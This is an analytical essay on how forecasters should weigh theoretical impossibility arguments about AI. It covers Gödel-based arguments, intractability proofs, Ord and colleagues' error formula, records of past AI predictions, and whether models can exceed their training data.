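They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also verify that proof step by step and so prove that a proof of G exists. This would contradict G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

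The Lucas–Penrose argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as a human mathematician. The statements it can prove are those of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove the sentence G that Gödel's method constructs for F.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

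The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply in 1960, which is that the third step claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F, which is assumed to describe his own reasoning, is consistent. People can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be sound, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

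Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that what they accept after careful scrutiny is consistent. He may be right, but the argument also requires the mathematician to know which system F describes him and that F is consistent. Without F, he cannot write down G, and a complete description of his reasoning might be too long for him to survey. If he only assumes that F is consistent, a machine can add the same assumption to its axioms, producing a stronger system with its own Gödel sentence.

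People also have blind spots that look much like the ones Gödel found in formal systems. In reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so it is true. Everyone else can consistently say so, but that doesn't make them better mathematicians than Lucas.

Penrose accepted that his conclusion had consequences for physics. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose thought human thinking may be a computation of some kind, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. If the brain did work this way, people could compute things that no ordinary computer can. But that claim about the brain would need evidence from physics or neuroscience, which Gödel's theorem does not provide.

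AI systems have recently proved new mathematical results. This does not refute Lucas and Penrose, since neither denied that machines can prove theorems, but it does show that their argument would have been of little use to a forecaster. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent machine cannot prove one specially constructed sentence, and it also cannot prove anything else that does not follow from its axioms. Most problems mathematicians work on may well have proofs in the standard axioms, and a machine can search for those proofs as a person does.

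### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is a kind of computation. They argue instead that nobody can feasibly get a machine to learn it from data. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that all but small cases are out of reach. They conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely in the next few decades.

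They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might display in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

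Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia therefore only has to beat chance slightly, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. According to Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, even this is intractable.

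The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist. (Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on conjectures that computer scientists widely believe but have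 not proved, such as that P is different from NP.)

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that her method also works on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with human behaviour. The proof therefore excludes only a method that could learn from every distribution, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. In Dardashti's terms, the mistake is in the mathematical structure that represents the physical assumptions.

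Guerzhoy shows the problem with ignoring this gap by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every step remains as valid as before, but the proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done for years. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure (a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for instance), and a learner suited to such structure may need far fewer examples.

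Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions from which a computer can draw examples efficiently, and according to Guerzhoy both their paper and van Rooij's public comments suggest that this restriction matters. If human thinking is an efficient computation, human behaviour has such a distribution. But so do many things that no person does, such as scrambling each input with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. The restriction therefore places human behaviour in a class with some unlearnable members, but doesn't show that it is one of them. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour good enough to show that it is as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is hard to learn, not that it is easy.

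The theorem is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although van Rooij and colleagues say it is a reliable one because they grant Dr. Ingenia perfect data. Perfect data does make her task easier than a real engineer's, but they also require her method to cope with any distribution, which makes the task harder, possibly much harder.

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the success of current AI by calling existing systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They say these systems do not meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is hard to believe when the human behaviour in question is writing. In Wang and Ma's experiment, GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens to choose from but was only as uncertain as someone choosing among 17. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.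 Van Rooij and colleagues may also be right that today's systems differ from people in many ways. But they add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which leaves it unclear what result they would accept as evidence against them.

### Children and evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection that human beings are a counterexample to a proof that human-like intelligence is infeasible. They point out that their theorem would hold even if everything the brain computes were easy to compute. A program can be easy to run but hard to find, just as a safe is easy to open for someone who knows the combination. The existence of adult brains therefore does not refute a claim about how hard it is to learn human behaviour.

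Children are a more serious difficulty, because they learn much of their behaviour from the people around them. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, and if thinking is computation, one method would be to simulate a newborn's brain and raise it. Nobody knows how to write that program, but the theorem is supposed to rule out every feasible method, including those not yet discovered. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children get more than a list of examples, since they also act, see what happens and receive correction. That would save the claim about Dr. Ingenia, but engineers could then avoid the limit by training machines the same way.

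Guerzhoy argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, he writes, then either P equals NP, contrary to what most computer scientists believe, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in an event that unlikely.

He leaves out the possibility that evolution used a very large amount of computation rather than being exponentially lucky. Intractability does not determine how much computation any single case needs, and evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms. It also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, because there were none until people existed. Evolution therefore shows that a process without foresight can produce human intelligence, but not that a company can do so in ten years by training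 a network on text.

The comparison with people is useful only against arguments whose premises also cover people. A proof that one training method must fail could be correct even though brains exist, because brains may not learn by that method. For example, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with small detectors cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece, and their theorem is still true even though people can tell by tracing the figure with a finger.

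## How much weight a theoretical limit should carry in an AI forecast

A forecaster needs a probability before anyone knows which proofs will apply to future machines. A good argument that a capability is impossible should lower that probability, but not to zero, because the argument may be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for allowing for this. They wrote about catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, but the formula works for any event. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then

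P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event X if the calculation is right (A). An expert who says that X is impossible is saying that P(X | A) is 0, but P(X) can still be well above 0.

Suppose that an argument, if sound, leaves some capability with a probability of 0.001. A forecaster thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would give the capability a probability of 0.3 if it is not. Then

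P(X) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0309

The resulting forecast of about 0.031 is 31 times the argument's own figure of 0.001, and 97% of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Replacing 0.001 with 0 would lower the forecast only to 0.030. But the argument still makes a large difference, since the forecaster would otherwise have said 0.3.

The hardest number to choose is P(X | not A). A reasonable starting point is the probability the forecaster would have given without hearing the argument, because a bad argument against X is not evidence for X. When Perry found the flaw in Kelvin's limit, geologists had the same grounds for estimating the Earth's age as they had before Kelvin. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these terms, but show that crude ones can be enough. If a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, and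 both P(not A) and P(X | not A) are one in a thousand, its overall probability is just over one in a million.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the argument gives a probability close to 0 or 1. A small chance of error hardly changes a forecast of 10%, but it lowers a forecast of near certainty. The correction therefore applies equally to people who believe they have proved that a capability must arrive and to those who believe they have proved it can't.

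### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Treating the calculations as independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If these probabilities are 0.999, 0.7 and 0.98, the argument has a 69% chance of being sound. Better evidence for the theory could raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

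Ord and colleagues' example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a fisherman. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake. Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was another failure of the model, because his assumption of a rigid interior mattered far more than the missing heat from radioactivity. Ord and colleagues classify it instead as a failure of theory, because nobody knew about radioactivity at the time.

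Slips in calculation are also common. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1 to 2% of doses are wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

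In a theorem about AI, the theory is mathematics and other people have usually checked the proof, so most of the doubt is about the model, such as Sikka and Sikka's account of how an agent uses a language model. The formula for P(A) also has no term for errors in how the conclusion is worded, which were part of the problem with the 40 K ceiling on superconductors. A forecaster therefore has to check that X is the event the argument is about, because otherwise even correct probabilities will give him an estimate for a different claim.

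Any argument can be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent one reduces the chance that all of them fail. Their example is a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study argued that such a black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

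However, the arguments must actually be independent. Kelvin's limits on the ages of the Earth and the Sun agreed, and both were wrong.

### Clarke's law and the prohibitions nobody remembers

It would help to know how often such prohibitions have failed. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave an answer in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. His first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. (In physics, Clarke added, "elderly" means over thirty.)

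Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints some of Clarke's cases of experts who made failed predictions. Clarke thought that some of them lacked nerve. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke thought that others lacked imagination, because they didn't foresee that a still undiscovered fact might prove them wrong. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know the chemistry of the stars, but astronomers later used the spectroscope to determine it from starlight. Rutherford mocked people who expected to harness atomic energy. He had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it takes to start one, and the first chain reaction ran five years after his death.

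Comte and Rutherford knew of no method and concluded that there was none, which is a much weaker argument than a derivation from a law of nature. Clarke's law does not distinguish between the two kinds of argument.

We also can't use Clarke's cases to estimate how often prohibitions fail, because people remember the ones that failed, such as Kelvin's, Paneth's and Pauling's, and forget the ones that held. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 prohibitions and 50 fail. If writers retell 40 of the failures and only 10 of the successes, their readers will think that 80% of prohibitions fail, when only 5% do.

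Theoretical limits that hold get little attention, because it isn't news when a perpetual motion machine doesn't work or a program fails to solve the halting problem. Sorting has a similar limit. A list of n different items can be in n! orders, and each comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Any method that always sorts the list by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes need at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which means 22 for ten items and about 18.5 million for a million items. No programmer can beat this limit, but it explicitly covers only sorting by comparison. When the items are numbers or codes, programmers can avoid it by grouping them by their first digit, then their next, without comparing any two.

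SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* records a correction by another science-fiction writer, Isaac Asimov. In 1977 he proposed that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was writing about pseudoscience, which accounts for most of the forgotten cases in which scientists correctly rejected an idea.

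Clarke's comparison has a further bias. A claim that something is possible, with no date attached, can be confirmed at any time but never refuted, while a claim that something is impossible can be refuted at any time but confirmed only by a proof. Without such a proof, the record can only shift in favor of the people who said "possible", even if both groups were equally good judges.

### Ninety-five predictions

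A fair record would include predictions whether or not they came true. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used such a record in *How We're Predicting AI* for a related question, when machines will match human abilities. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

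Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

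The comparison with failed predictions is less damning than it looks, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. The wide disagreement is stronger evidence, since predictions that differ by fifty years cannot all be close to the truth. Such disagreement is also what we would expect from research on expertise, which finds that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting when something will be invented.

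Armstrong and Sotala recommend analysing a prediction before relying on anyone's judgement. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) apply the same method to claims of impossibility, which they also count as predictions. The forecaster restates the claim as something people could observe, looks for premises its author left unstated, adds the available evidence, and only then asks experts about the points that remain.

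For example, Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a machine's observable behavior, so they extract a weaker claim from it, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They also identify a hidden premise that someone who doubts Lucas can specifically dispute, that a real program is more like a perfect reasoner, which has already drawn every consequence of its axioms, than like a person.

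Another of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's argument, based on the "no free lunch" theorems, that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This limit hardly restricts the future, though it seems to rule out AI, because it allows a program to do better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet. A claim restated this way rules out less, so it usually leaves a forecaster less certain about the future, but it is also more likely to be true.

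### Forecasts that were too low, and some that were too high

More recent forecasts of AI have often been too cautious. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) took part in a tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions with known answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

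Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well, with about as many dates too early as too late. Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and when Alexander checked, nine milestones had come earlier than the new group expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the group's 90% confidence range. ChatGPT came out three months after the second survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

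In six years, the typical predicted date had moved back by three years, although the technology had advanced. Alexander suspects that many respondents just picked a date that felt comfortably far away. If so, the 2016 group may have been lucky. That group also gave 2061 or 2138 for human-level AI, depending on how Grace phrased the question.

The 2016 survey forecast that a machine would first prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the other survey forecast 2037. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If at least one of these results is worthy of a top journal, the 2016 forecast was forty years too late.

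Forecasters who expect rapid progress have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table combines some of their median forecasts with results from the 2022 tournament.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
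| Best score on Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, programming tasks, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg (experts) | $7.50 per kg |
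| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 600,000 tonnes (experts) | 10,000 tonnes |

The programming forecast may have been better than it looks, because faulty questions may have held the scores down, though Epoch AI doubts they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would have scored about 84%.

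Individual forecasters also overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. One, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, somewhat overestimated benchmark scores for 2025 and greatly underestimated revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks a well-known scenario of very fast progress and finds that OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, while its valuation and the speed-up that AI gave to AI research were lower.

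This evidence bears on the other term in the formula, the probability a forecaster gives to a capability when no sound argument rules it out. For AI benchmarks, forecasters have more often set that probability too low than too high. The correction should be modest, because the tournament had only a handful of AI questions and progress on them can be correlated. The evidence doesn't test theoretical limits directly, since few of these forecasters relied on a theorem.

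### Possible is not soon

The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts failed although no law of nature stood in the way. Engineers already knew how to do both, and experts still overestimated the amount of carbon captured by a factor of 60. A forecast with a date needs two probabilities:

P(X by 2030) = P(X is possible) × P(X by 2030 | X is possible)

The probability that an AI capability arrives by a given date is the probability that it is possible, multiplied by the probability that it arrives by then if it is possible. Refuting a theoretical limit raises only the first probability. If a forecaster raises it from 50% to 100% and thinks a possible capability has a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, the forecast rises from 2% to 4%.

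Clarke's own essay includes the example of Charles Babbage, who worked out the correct principles of an automatic computer in the nineteenth century. But engineers could not yet make parts as precise as he needed, and fast computers were not possible until the electronics of the 1940s. Someone who said in 1840 that no law forbids such a machine would have been right, even though it was still a century away.

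The founders of AI made a similar mistake. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, was wildly inaccurate, although Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available because the leading experts wrote it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the researchers' methods, foresaw their difficulties much better. But a sceptic like Dreyfus can be right about the methods of his day for decades without having found a permanent limit.

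The human brain is the best evidence that the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) tries to use it to estimate when AI will reach that level. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years of life, which the largest AI training runs already exceed. Engineers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution could have used no more than 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that AI developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He then assumes that each further tenfold increase in computation is equally likely to be the one that yields such an algorithm.

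If developers have reached 10³⁰ and do a thousand times more computation by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this because his model may be wrong, but adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The result is only a rough guide, since he has no evidence for giving each factor of ten equal odds. Still, even an optimist who starts from a working example of intelligence gets only about 10% for 2030.

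### Can a model exceed its training data?

A theoretical limit often cited in arguments about the future of AI is that a model can never exceed its training data, because processing data cannot add information. A forecaster can examine this claim by asking what law it relies on, what quantity that law limits, whether there is a way around the limit, and what has happened when people tried to get around it.

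The law is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X on average. If someone computes Z from Y and uses no other source of information about X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a number plate begins with B or 8, no software can recover the answer from that photograph, although software can still guess and produce a sharp B.

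*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. Let Pₜ stand for the model's parameters after t rounds, Qₜ for the training data it generates from them, and X for the capability it is supposed to acquire. If nothing else in the process carries any signal about X,

I(X; Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Pₜ, Qₜ) = I(X; Pₜ)

so the loop can keep or lose information about X but cannot gain any. The paper states the condition plainly, and adds that outside data or a check against the true answer breaks it.

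#### What the inequality limits

Mutual information does not depend on how long it takes to work something out. Someone who learns that two primes multiply to 8,051 has, by this measure, complete information about the primes. Working out that they are 83 and 97 adds no information, although he may not have known it a minute earlier. If the primes had several hundred digits, he could have complete information yet never find them.

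The inequality is even less restrictive in mathematics, where it places no limit on how many theorems a model can prove. Whether a theorem follows from given axioms is not a matter of chance, so the measured uncertainty is zero on both sides of the inequality.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, a quantity it calls epiplexity. Epiplexity excludes whatever looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose results no quick test can tell from coin tosses. On this measure, computation can create information and the order of the data can matter, neither of which is possible on the older measure. The paper reports that estimates of epiplexity track how well models do on later tasks. It explains how processing can be useful without violating the inequality,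 but it does not show that a model trained only on its own output will keep improving.

"Exceed its training data" can also mean doing better than the people who produced the data. Suppose eleven people label each picture in a collection, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time, and a model that learns to give the majority answer will beat every one of them by using information that was in the data but that no single person had.

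#### Search with a check

A model can get more from computation if its results are checked. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in 50 attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. A checker can pick out the correct solutions, and the model can train on those until it succeeds more often. Learning this way is slow because each verdict carries at most one bit on average, and only about 0.14 bits when one attempt in 50 passes, but a computer can check millions of attempts.

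In an early demonstration in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It used the rules, which fit on a page, to determine who had won each game it played against itself. OpenAI's manuscripts are a more recent example. Whatever the model learned from its training data, that data did not contain a Lean proof of a result that nobody had proved before.

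The evidence for the limit comes mainly from loops without a good check. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. This is partly a result of sampling. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. The survey also describes a "Matthew effect", in which a model produces plenty of training examples for problems it finds easy and almost none for those it finds hard. A checker doesn't fix this, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to select. The survey also warns that when models grade themselves, their feedback is biased and unstable.

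*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues for a limit more carefully than most. It cites the data-processing inequality, but describes its thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem and accepts that conservation of information does not determine which method to use. Its main claim is that self-improvement needs symbolic model synthesis, which roughly means constructing explicit models that explain the data. It also counts any neural network that genuinely does this as a model-synthesis system. This makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender could say that any network that improved itself was doing model synthesis. Its better point is that a change is an improvement only by some standard, and that standard has to stay meaningful as the system changes.

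How much weight the inequality deserves therefore depends on the forecast. If the forecast is about whether a model will correctly state the birthday of a stranger who appears nowhere in its data, the argument is practically certain to be sound, and its answer can only be a guess. The inequality is still true but does not apply to whether a model will prove a theorem that nobody has proved, so it should not change that forecast. Business strategy and most of experimental science lie in between, because the checks there are slow, expensive or disputed.

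Those who expect a firm limit should change their minds if models trained with automatic checks begin to solve problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts, and the gains carry over to subjects without such checks. Those who expect self-training to keep working should change theirs if it only helps models find more quickly the answers they could already find with enough attempts, or if progress stops wherever people have to do the checking.
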